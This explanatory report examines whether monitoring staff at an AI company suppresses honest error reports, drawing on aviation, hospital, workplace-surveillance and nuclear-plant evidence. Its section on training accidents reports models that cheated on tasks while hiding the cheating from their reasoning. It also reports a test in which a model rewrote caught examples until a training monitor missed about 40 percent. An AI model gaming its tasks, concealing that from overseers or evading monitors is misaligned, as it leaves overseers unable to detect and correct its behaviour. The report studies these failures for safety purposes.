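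A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made incident reporting in civil aviation compulsory, forbade the authorities to disclose reports, and barred prosecutions based on them, according to *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for an international conference. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from punishment and discipline for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report can bring a fine, and breaching confidentiality is also an offense.

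GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists who wrote a guide to just culture, reported that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of their new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase greatly exaggerates how much more candid the controllers became. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of those under the new system, about three times as many. The other 930 or so reports covered kinds of events that controllers hadn't reported before, including radio failures and aircraft that strayed from their instructions, so some of these events were presumably nobody's fault, or a pilot's.

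Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, but the starting point may have been unusually low. If pilots were still filing half as many reports in 2001 as in 1996, a 75 percent increase would have brought them back to only 87.5 percent of the 1996 level (0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875). The law may have partly repaired the damage done in 1997.

The increase lasted, though. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and by March 2007 it was still averaging about 3,700 a year. It learned from the reports that private pilots were straying onto runways mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, the number of such events fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Since the overall number of reports didn't fall, pilots probably hadn't just stopped reporting these events.

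It is hard to say how much of this was due to immunity, because mandatory reporting and confidentiality began at the same time. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also wrote to every controller, held briefings, and set up a new department that told people what came of their reports. Staying silent had also become riskier, because a pilot might report the same event and the controller was safe only if he had reported it too. In the model of an employee's choice, the law made it safer to report a mistake and riskier to hide one. It didn't obviously change how closely anyone watched controllers, whose radio calls and radar pictures investigators can replay.

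Moxon, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, reported that Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many incident reports after three controllers were prosecuted, even though the court did not punish them. The case followed a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, when a Delta Air Lines crew had to abandon a takeoff in poor visibility because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The court found the three controllers "not to be devoid of blame." The head of the Dutch air traffic service said it was still suffering as a result.

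The organizations that supplied these figures wanted legal protection for reports, and they mostly published percentages without the underlying counts. Still, the changes are large and in the direction that critics of suspicion would predict. The Danish events of 1997 may be the best guide to the case of the engineer who copied a folder to the contractors' storage area. Like the pilots, she would be writing for people who want to fix a problem, and would have to guess who else might read her report. If the pilots' reaction was typical, an AI company could lose many reports just by letting its insider threat team read them, even if it disciplined no one. But the pilots had to worry about the press and the courts, and a company's engineers might mind a security analyst less.

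### Hospital units that reported more errors

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson examined how people in small hospital teams respond to drug errors. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors and near misses per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson also sent a survey about the units to 289 of their nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

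Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Either the highly rated managers were somehow causing errors, or their staff were hiding fewer of them.

Edmondson favored the second explanation and had some evidence for it. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions were unrelated to how staff rated the unit. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error counts, spent time in each unit and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard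 Magazine quoted another nurse who was "made to feel like a two-year-old".

With only eight units, much of this could be chance, including the difference between 0.79 and 0.31. Answers to the survey's most direct question about punishment, whether the unit held mistakes against people, had a correlation of only 0.44 with detected errors, which is too weak to mean much in so small a sample. So the study ties reporting more firmly to good coaching than to the absence of punishment. Edmondson also conceded that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so well-led units might have made either fewer or more errors than badly led ones.

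Edmondson compared existing units without assigning managers or changing any rules. Managers treated mistakes differently from unit to unit, while the investigators' checks were much the same everywhere. Staff in the better-led units evidently volunteered errors even though someone read the charts every day. Staff in the other units seem to have held back, even though they had a confidential channel run by outsiders. Engineers with harsh managers could likewise hold back from using an AI company's protected reporting line. A company-wide survey might miss the problem, because Edmondson found the effect in small work groups, and two teams in the same building can differ widely.

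Voluntary reports added errors that daily chart reviews hadn't caught. Reviews also miss errors in auditing, where colleagues routinely check each other's files. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) noted in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* that reviewers rarely find more than half of the errors researchers plant in working papers. A mislabeled batch of training data is probably at least as hard to spot as a wrong figure in an audit, so a company that loses honest reports shouldn't expect reviewers to make up for the loss.

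### What employees say about their own security mistakes

In a phishing email, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or persuade the reader to open malicious software. An employee who falls for one has made an honest security mistake, and may be the first to realize it. Several surveys have asked people whether they report such mistakes.

Vumetric's *Making security mistakes may come with a high price for employees* (2022) describes a survey by the email security company Tessian in which 21 percent of employees said they didn't report security incidents, up from 16 percent in 2020. The article links the rise to harsher consequences. That could be right, but two surveys two years apart can't establish it, especially when much else about office work changed in between. For example, half of employees blamed misdirected emails on pressure to send them quickly, up from 34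 percent in 2020, and people under that pressure may also have less time to report incidents.

Other surveys give very different figures for fear:

- A quarter of workers were too scared to report security problems, according to a 2024 survey by the security company Arctic Wolf, which ITPro's *The worst thing an employee could do* cites.
- Daily Security Review's *Employee Fear of Reprisal Leads to Unreported Cyber Attacks* gives 17 percent for fear of punishment and another 17 percent for fear of blame. In the same survey, 11 percent said they would try to fix the problem themselves without telling the security team.
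- Half of employees feared repercussions, according to a poll by the training company ThinkCyber, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Employees Fear Punishment for Reporting Security Mistakes*.

ThinkCyber ran its poll at a security trade show, where many respondents were probably security professionals judging how their colleagues feel. Most of these figures come from companies that sell security products or training, and they measure what people say rather than what they do. The fear may still be reasonable, because a report by the security firm Egress, also cited by ITPro, found that just over half of employees who fell for phishing faced discipline.

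Researchers who advise employers tend to accept that punishment backfires. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, British guidance on running phishing tests, warns that people who fear punishment are unlikely to report quickly, "if at all". Renaud (2021), in *Why companies shouldn't shame employees*, argued that people who feel shamed after a lapse often withdraw or get angry. Both claims fit the Danish and Dutch survey figures, but those surveys didn't compare staff under heavy and light monitoring, so they bear on the effects of punishment but not those of monitoring.

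The closest experiment from the insider threat field measured real behavior, but it didn't involve mistakes. In 2020, psychologists posing as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*. They based the three messages on real ones and made each more blatant than the last. No more than 39 percent of the employees reported the approach. The psychologists later interviewed employees who had and hadn't reported it about topics including anonymity and retaliation.

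Most of these employees didn't report the messages, even though they had done nothing wrong. Some may never have read the messages or thought about them further. MITRE varied neither monitoring nor punishment, so the experiment can't show how either affects reporting. It does suggest that much silence is unrelated to fear of exposing one's own errors. A company that removed that fear would still have to make reporting easy and show employees that it was worth the effort.

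A company could adapt this method to study self-reports. Many employers already test staff with fake phishing emails, and the security team knows who clicked on the link, so it can calculate what share of them reported it. This avoids Edmondson's difficulty because the team knows the true number of mistakes. If the company introduced a new monitoring tool in some offices a few months before others, it could compare reporting rates in the two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the reporting rate from 40 to 30 percent, it would need about 360 people in each group who clicked. A large AI company could probably reach that number over several rounds of tests. The result would apply most directly to small errors, because security teams don't normally suspect people who fall for phishing emails of spying.

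### Electronic monitoring and behavior at work

Research on electronic monitoring at work studies conditions closer to those of an insider threat program, but it measures outcomes less relevant to a safety team. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined the results of 63 studies, most of them from the United States. One of the four outcomes they examined was counterproductive behavior (listed in the table as misconduct), which includes loafing online, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues.

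| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Misconduct | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Monitoring was associated with slightly less satisfaction, slightly more stress and slightly more misconduct. It made no detectable difference to performance, although Siegel and colleagues had expected an improvement. The correlation with misconduct was 0.09, so whether an employee is monitored explains less than 1 percent of the variation in misconduct. If 200 employees, half of them monitored, were divided into a better-behaved half and a worse-behaved half, about 55 of the 100 monitored employees would fall into the worse half, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

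The average correlation between monitoring and misconduct also doesn't hold everywhere. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it follows a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in nearly three settings out of ten. An AI company can't tell from the average whether it would be one of them.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. Only one of the studies of misconduct took place in a laboratory, and most field studies of monitoring compared people or workplaces that already differed. Employers may install monitoring because they have a problem with misconduct. The studies also relied on employees or their coworkers to report misconduct. If monitoring makes people less willing to admit misconduct, as critics fear, some of it would be missing from their answers, and the true relationship would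 be stronger than the table shows.

Some of the dissatisfaction may come from performance targets and feedback, which aren't part of insider threat programs. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where employees had performance targets and −0.08 where they didn't, and −0.31 where the monitoring system gave feedback and −0.10 where it gave none. An engineer who never hears from the security team may therefore mind its software less than a call-center worker minds a system that times every call. But she may also resent it more, because it implies a more serious suspicion than being slow. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and these older studies provide very little evidence about software that can read and interpret an employee's chats, so they are a poor guide to either reaction at an AI company in 2026.

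How an employer monitors seems to matter too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), another review that pools earlier studies, found that organizations can expect better attitudes from staff if they monitor more transparently and less invasively. US government guidance on insider threats calls for the opposite, requiring agencies to be able to record keystrokes and advising them to keep the alert rules secret. More recent work has also looked at well-being rather than error reports. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg), for example, tested whether employees' well-being depends on what they think monitoring is for and whether they have a say in it.

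*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that tried to show that monitoring causes misconduct. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The researchers acknowledged that this was only a correlation, so they ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The employees who were told about the surveillance cheated more than the others.

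Thiel and colleagues think this happens because monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. The experimenters also varied fairness, by being more or less respectful and by paying or withholding a promised reward, but they did not vary punishment. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat, which gives some support to the idea of positive deterrence.

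The news coverage slightly overstated the evidence. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reported that monitored staff may "even steal more", but the finding about stealing comes from the survey, not the experiment. Thiel and colleagues also note earlier research in which monitoring deterred theft by restaurant workers. That theft is perhaps a better comparison for copying model weights than the experiment, in which people could cheat on a short task for strangers. An employee thinking of copying weights would know that the company was looking for exactly that and would dismiss him for it.

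It also differs from admitting a mistake. If monitoring makes employees feel less responsible for their conduct, the engineer might feel less obliged to mention the folder she misplaced. She might even assume that the security team's software has already detected it and that she doesn't need to report it. Self-reports would then fall even if nobody was afraid, and a promise of immunity wouldn't help much. None of these studies tested this possibility, but a company willing to give up some secrecy could partly guard against it by telling staff what its tools don't catch.

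### Surveillance outside work

Research on government surveillance offers even weaker evidence. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Traffic dropped after the leaks, which Penney took as a sign that people were avoiding subjects that might attract attention. But traffic figures can't show why people stayed away, and public interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news.

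Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, used an experiment instead. She reminded some participants of government surveillance, then asked how willing they would be to react to an imaginary Facebook post about US airstrikes. Participants who knew about the surveillance and accepted it as necessary were less willing to voice opinions they thought were unpopular. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

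Penney and Stoycheff both studied the effects of knowing one is being watched when penalties stayed the same. Their results make it more plausible that observation alone can make people cautious. But a Wikipedia reader can avoid trouble by not looking something up. The engineer has already copied the folder, and the copying may be logged whether or not she reports it.

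## Whether logs and warning signs can tell a mistake from sabotage

If a security team could reliably tell mistakes from sabotage by reading logs, an AI company would lose much less when its staff stopped admitting errors. For that to work, the logs would have to show intent, most alarms would have to be correct, and few errors could go unrecorded.

### One change, two possible motives

Suppose another engineer is tidying the code that tests new models before release and gives a setting a clearer name. One of the safety checks still looks for the old name, doesn't find it, and skips itself without an error message. The next test report lists no failures because the check didn't run. Three weeks later, somebody notices that the check is off.

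The company's version control system, which keeps a history of every change to the code, records his name, the time, the exact lines he edited and the name of the colleague who approved the edit. It would record the same details if he had switched the check off on purpose. A test can show that the check is off, but not whether he knew his edit would switch it off, because the code has the same effect whatever he was thinking.

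A screen recording might clear the engineer with the folder, but it would help this engineer less, because he edited the line he meant to edit and the only doubt is whether he foresaw the result.

Logs sometimes contain evidence of intent, usually in what people wrote or did around the time of the act. Prosecutors in the OpenAI case rely partly on questions to chatbots, and Google went back through Linwei Ding's earlier uploads only after it learned of his startup. If an AI coding agent made the engineer's edit for him, the company may still have his instructions to it, and a request to rename the setting everywhere would suggest that he wanted the check to keep working. But a lack of such evidence proves little either way, because honest engineers don't normally write down that they mean no harm.

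### Reason's decision tree

James Reason, who thought that most unsafe acts were blameless, drew up a decision tree to identify the exceptions. An organization asks a series of questions about a single act, and the answers place it somewhere on a range from sabotage to blameless error.

Reason first asks whether the person meant to do what he did and, if so, whether he also meant the consequences. Somebody who intended both has committed sabotage or something close to it, and the other questions don't arise. The engineer certainly meant to rename the setting, but the logs can't settle whether he meant to disable the check, so the company has to assume an answer before it can go on. Suppose it assumes he didn't.

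Reason then asks whether the person had taken alcohol or another unauthorized substance and, if so, whether there was a medical reason. Nothing suggests this here. An engineer's exhaustion after a week of late nights doesn't count as this kind of impairment, though it matters later.

The next question is whether he knowingly broke a rule. Suppose the company requires anyone who edits test code to rerun the full set of tests. He did, and they passed because the missing check produced no error. If he had knowingly skipped them, Reason would still have the company ask whether the rule was available, intelligible, correct and workable before calling him reckless. If the full set takes nine hours and engineers must submit several edits a day, nobody can follow the rule, and most of the fault lies with whoever wrote it. He would have less excuse for skipping tests that take ten minutes.

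Since the engineer broke no rule, the company applies the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, a writer on human factors in aviation. The company asks whether someone with similar training and experience, knowing only what the engineer knew at the time, would probably have acted differently. Reason suggested asking the engineer's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made the same mistake. If they can't be sure, the company shouldn't blame the engineer. If they can, it should look for gaps in his training or experience before it calls the error negligent.

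Software companies can run this test unusually well. The colleague who approved the edit had similar training, looked at the same lines and also missed the problem, so the review was already a partial substitution test. The company could also give the same task, in a copy of the code, to five engineers who haven't heard about the incident. If four of them disable the check too, the real defect is that the code lets a safety check be disabled without warning. This also avoids a problem with asking peers for their opinion, which is that people who know the outcome tend to find the mistake more obvious than it was. The five engineers should be as tired as he was, though that may be harder to arrange.

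Reason's last test is the person's history. Someone with a record of unsafe acts who has passed the earlier tests is still blameless, but may need training or counseling. The National Insider Threat Task Force, by contrast, wants programs to keep a history so they can spot suspicious patterns. An engineer who has admitted two earlier mistakes might therefore get coaching from a safety team and a new inquiry from a security team, both based on the same file.

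The tree sorts honest errors well, but it can't establish that an error was honest. An engineer passes the substitution test if an innocent engineer could easily have made the same edit, but a saboteur can pass too, because sabotage can look ordinary. How far an AI company can safely presume innocence depends on how rare malicious employees are and how much an alarm should raise its suspicion of a particular employee.

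### How many of the people it flags are guilty

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. Its detection software flags 90 percent of the malicious employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average:

- malicious employees flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- innocent employees flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- share of flagged employees who are malicious: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8 percent

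If one employee in 1,000 is malicious, and the software flags 90 percent of malicious employees and 1 percent of honest ones, about eleven of every twelve people it flags have done nothing malicious. A manager who hears only the 90 and 1 percent figures could easily mistake an alarm for near proof. An alarm does raise the chance that a given employee is malicious, from 0.1 percent to 8 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the software would have to flag only about one honest employee in 1,100.

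These figures also describe a single round of judgments, but monitoring software runs all the time. If it assessed employees every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 570 innocent employees at least once in a year. Real errors probably aren't independent, because the software would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, such as those whose job is to move data. Fewer employees would then come under suspicion, but some would be under suspicion almost all the time.

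The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, contains a similar calculation. Its committee imagined 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, the same base rate of one in a thousand. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The committee thought this was better than anyone should expect from a real polygraph. An agency could choose between a sensitive setting, which catches most spies, and a strict one, which limits false alarms.

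| Detector | Malicious people caught | Malicious people missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at the imagined AI company | 4.5 of 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 8 percent |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 of 10 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5 percent |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 of 10 | 8 | 39 | 5 percent |

At its sensitive setting, this polygraph flags 16 percent of honest employees and still misses two spies. The AI company's imagined software is far better, so the 8 percent figure is rather generous. The committee concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to justify relying on them to screen federal employees. A 1988 US law keeps most private employers from using polygraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector used to search a large workforce for a few culprits.

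The committee did see some use in polygraph screening. It thought the tests probably deter some violations and lead more people to admit to them, because employees believe the machine works. Supporters of close monitoring make a similar argument about logs. But the committee warned that security agencies could lose skilled people because of false positives or the fear of them.

A company can improve these odds with the same software by monitoring fewer people. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 employees can copy model weights, and 2 of the 5 malicious employees are among them, since a thief would want that access. If the software monitored only those 200, it would flag an average of 1.8 malicious people and about 2 innocent ones, so nearly half of the people flagged would be malicious. The company would not monitor the other three malicious employees, though they would have less to steal.

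Honest reports also make it easier to pick out the malicious employees. Suppose all 50 innocent alarms come from real mistakes, and half of the people involved had already told the company what they did. If the security team can clear those 25 quickly by comparing their accounts with the logs, and almost none of the malicious employees came forward, 25 innocent people and 4 or 5 malicious ones remain. The share who are malicious rises from 8 percent to about 15 percent. If fear then stops people from reporting, the share falls back to 8 percent, and the security team has twice as many innocent people to investigate. A chilling effect would therefore hurt the security team as well as the safety team. Reports would help less if malicious employees learned to report small slips as cover.

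### Judging colleagues by how they behave

Insider threat programs also rely on people to notice behavioral indicators. Much of the evidence for these indicators comes from the histories of known culprits, which can't show how often innocent people show the same signs.

Research on lie detection measures both how often people miss lies and how often they mistake the truth for a lie, and its results are discouraging. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies and found that people told lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. People judged 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truthful statements to be lies. If employees were no better at spotting malicious colleagues, their suspicion of someone would raise the chance that the person was malicious from 0.1 percent to about 0.12 percent. The National Research Council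 found that some methods based on facial expressions, voice and other aspects of demeanor showed promise, but that no such method had outperformed the polygraph.

Being suspected may cause some of the warning signs. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph test like liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatized group. An engineer who suspects that security staff are watching him may become guarded and irritable, and his colleagues may report him for it.

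The comparison is limited because most lie detection studies ask strangers to judge short statements, whereas colleagues have known each other for months or years. Some behavioral indicators, such as an undisclosed second job, are also facts a company can check rather than impressions of a person's mood. A company would do well to treat the two differently. For example, it can look into an undeclared business that an employee founded abroad without deciding whether the employee seemed nervous.

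### What records miss and what people don't report

Even a perfect detector can use only what the records contain. Hospitals have tested how much their records capture. They keep detailed patient records and also ask staff to report incidents, so researchers can compare which events appear in each source for the same patients.

The injuries found in patient records barely overlap with those that are reported. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals, in which trained nurses and doctors had found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care and not by the patient's illness. Only 18 of these events (3.6 percent) also appeared in staff incident reports, patients' complaints or legal claims, and staff had reported just 10 of those.

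A hospital that read only the records could still miss useful information. The reporting systems held 422 reports, most of them from staff, about 348 of the patients in the sample. For 286 of those patients, the reviewers had found no adverse event. Many of the reports about these 286 patients probably described near misses or departures from procedure, which don't count as adverse events if nobody is injured. A safety team would want to know about them, because a near miss can reveal a hazard before it hurts someone.

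Staff also seemed to report the events a hospital could learn most from. On a six-point scale of preventability, the events staff reported averaged 4.6, compared with 3.0 for those nobody reported. Staff reported only 10 events, so this evidence is weak.

*Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) found even less overlap on a smaller scale. The researchers worked with five family doctors and looked for adverse events in five ways: reports by the doctors, reports by pharmacists, a survey of patients, a random sample of medical records, and a review of every patient who had died. They found 68 events, and no two methods found the same one. The patient survey found the most.

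Some reports are missing for reasons other than fear. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that in many cases staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, or said that recording such events wasn't standard practice. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) explains that the inspectors asked hospitals about 266 harm events among Medicare patients and that 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' incident reporting and surveillance systems. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. A company that promised its engineers complete immunity could still miss errors if nobody had told them which ones to report.

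An AI company's logs are more complete than a patient's chart because software writes them automatically, while charts depend on staff who may be tired at the end of a shift. But logs cover only the events that somebody decided to log. The version control system records the engineer's edit, but only the engineer can report that he nearly made the same mistake last month and caught it.

### Three accidents in training

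Some recent errors at AI companies show how far records can replace people's own accounts of what happened. All of them involve the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs that a model is cheating, so companies try not to reward or penalize the model for what it writes there, in case it learns to leave those signs out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cases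 in which it cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The affected run was small and not part of any model that Google released.

Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought that the training was going well. The error had corrupted the record that a reviewer would normally check for problems. The passage that Cheng quotes explains how Google measured the damage but not how anyone discovered the accident, so it is not evidence for or against relying on logs to find such errors. Google would help other companies by saying whether a test, a routine review or an engineer's admission led to the discovery.

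Anthropic disclosed a similar error in April 2026. In about 8 percent of the training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model, a technical fault let the program that scored the model's work see the model's reasoning. The same fault had affected two earlier models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all avoided this mistake.

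The post argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the fault. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000, though the auditor would still have to know what to look for. But Anthropic had also made an earlier error of the same kind that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. An audit of 100 samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including an affected one, and a 95 percent chance would have required about 30,000 samples. For faults this rare, a report from the person who built the task would take much less work than an audit, provided that person had noticed the fault.

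According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to automatically detect scoring programs that had been given models' reasoning, and found some when it scanned past training runs. This is the best example here of using records to find a mistake instead of relying on staff to admit it, and OpenAI can use the same system to check future runs. It worked because someone had already identified this type of mistake and written a detector for it. However, OpenAI had already released some of the affected models before the scan.

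None of these accounts describes the errors as sabotage, and the Alignment Forum post gives an innocent explanation. But someone who wanted to make a model's reasoning less trustworthy could have caused much the same fault, and the training records would look alike. Self-reports might not have helped either, because the engineers responsible may never have realized their mistake.

### The security team's reply

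Security teams can fairly object that false-alarm calculations prove less than they seem to, because an alert only opens an inquiry, and the number that matters is how many innocent people remain under suspicion at the end. The National Research Council took a similar view of polygraphs, saying that if agencies used them for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not be grounds for action against an employee.

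A good follow-up check can clear most of the innocent employees who were flagged. Suppose the imagined AI company rechecks the 50 innocent and 4 or 5 malicious employees it flagged, with a method that confirms 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly implicates 5 percent of the innocent. About 4 malicious employees and 2 or 3 innocent ones remain under suspicion, so roughly 62 percent of the remaining suspects are malicious. Doctors often screen patients this way, with a cheap test followed by a more accurate one. The committee pointed out that the polygraph had no such follow-up.

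Whether an AI company can tell a mistake from sabotage by investigating further depends on the type of incident. When someone copies files, investigators can find out what the files were, where they went and whether the person has a company in Beijing. When someone disables a safety check, a closer look at the version history shows only the name and changed lines that investigators already had. The best follow-up in that case is to talk to the engineer and the colleague who approved the edit, or to repeat the task with other engineers. The security team then needs people to speak frankly, and they will be less inclined to if earlier inquiries went badly for honest staff.

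The burden of false alarms also depends on what an inquiry involves. If an analyst reads logs for an hour per alarm, 50 false alarms take a little over a week of one person's time, and the employees need never know. The analyst could even work without their names, much as some airlines study flight data without telling managers who was flying. But if an inquiry involves an interview and a suspended account, the company puts 50 honest people through it for every 4 or 5 culprits, and their colleagues will hear about it.

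Security teams also hope that AI tools will lower the error rate, which is plausible. A language model can read a flagged engineer's work assignments, see that his task that week was to tidy up the settings, and clear him in seconds. But it can't find evidence of intent that isn't in the records, and even this check requires it to read more of what employees write.

There is little evidence that such tools make fewer mistakes about real staff. In 2003, the National Research Council's committee thought that combining several screening methods should help in theory, but it found no serious studies of this. Since then, researchers have often tested detection software on artificial logs released by Carnegie Mellon's CERT program, in which a computer generates the activity of both ordinary employees and attackers. Researchers therefore know who the attackers are, but the artificial employees make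 only the mistakes that their designers thought of. A high score on these logs is weak evidence of how well the software would judge a real engineer who renames a setting at midnight.

Anthropic has published a more realistic test, though of software that monitors AI models rather than people. It ran its training monitor on known examples of models gaming their tasks, and the monitor caught about 90 percent of them often enough to treat them as a severe problem. Anthropic then let a model rewrite some of the caught examples over several rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning, and about 40 percent of those dropped below that threshold. A detector's score on ordinary cases can therefore overstate how well it would do against a determined opponent. These figures also leave out the rate of false alarms, which matters at least as much when a company monitors its staff.

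An AI company could measure both rates for its own staff. To estimate how often the software catches culprits, it could have a few trusted employees act out a theft or a harmful change in a protected copy of its systems. To estimate how often the software wrongly flags people, it could run the software over last year's logs and count how many known honest mistakes are marked as suspicious. The second test would need a good collection of honest mistakes, including ones that no alarm had picked up, and most of the undetected ones would have to come from employees who chose to report them.

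## What happened to reporting in nuclear and intelligence work

Nuclear plants, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies are the nearest precedents for an AI company because they have long had to guard against their own staff while relying on the same people to report mistakes. The evidence is mostly interviews, inspection findings and internal papers that became public years later, rather than counts of self-reports.

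### Fear in the control room at Watts Bar

US nuclear plants have strict rules about insiders. They vet employees before letting them enter sensitive areas alone, test them at random for drugs, and train them to report colleagues who behave strangely. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also expects plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can raise safety concerns with their managers and the commission without fear of retaliation. The commission set out this expectation in a 1996 policy statement, added guidance in 2005, and issued a broader policy on safety culture in 2011.

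When the commission concludes that staff are afraid to speak, it can send the plant's owner a public letter about a "chilled work environment". The letter carries no fine. On March 23, 2016, the commission sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The commission asked TVA for an independent assessment, a plan of action within 30 days and a prompt notice to the workforce.

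The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began looking into Watts Bar in late 2015. In January 2016 the TVA Office of the Inspector General received a complaint about a chilled and hostile environment in operations, the department that runs the reactors, and passed what it learned to the commission. After interviewing staff and reviewing allegations, the commission concluded in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) that operators did not feel free to raise concerns because they feared retaliation. It had found no serious safety violations, but it had information that people outside the control room had unduly influenced the licensed operators inside it, and that this had affected how the operators ran the plant.

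Watts Bar already had two internal reporting channels, a program for logging and fixing faults and another for employees who would rather not go to their own manager. According to the letter, both had given managers chances to notice that the safety culture was changing, but managers had not fully acknowledged or acted on the information. An AI company could also set up a good reporting line and then fail to act on what it learns from it.

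Workers' reluctance to raise concerns came from management pressure, not from an insider threat program. TVA was preparing to start a second reactor, and its vice president for nuclear licensing acknowledged that some workers may have felt intimidated by managers or thought production came before safety, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*. Every US nuclear plant follows much the same rules on vetting and observing staff, but the commission's finding concerned one department of one plant. The security rules therefore can't be the main explanation, though they may have made frightened workers more careful.

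The commission did not measure how many slips operators kept to themselves, so the case says more about raising concerns than about self-reports.

Repairing the damage took years. In April 2017, nearly 13 months after the letter, TVA's inspector general found that the plant still lacked a proper safety culture (Lochbaum, 2017, *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*). Lochbaum had followed similar problems at the Millstone plant from 1996 to 2000 and at Davis-Besse from 2002 to 2004, so slow recovery isn't unusual.

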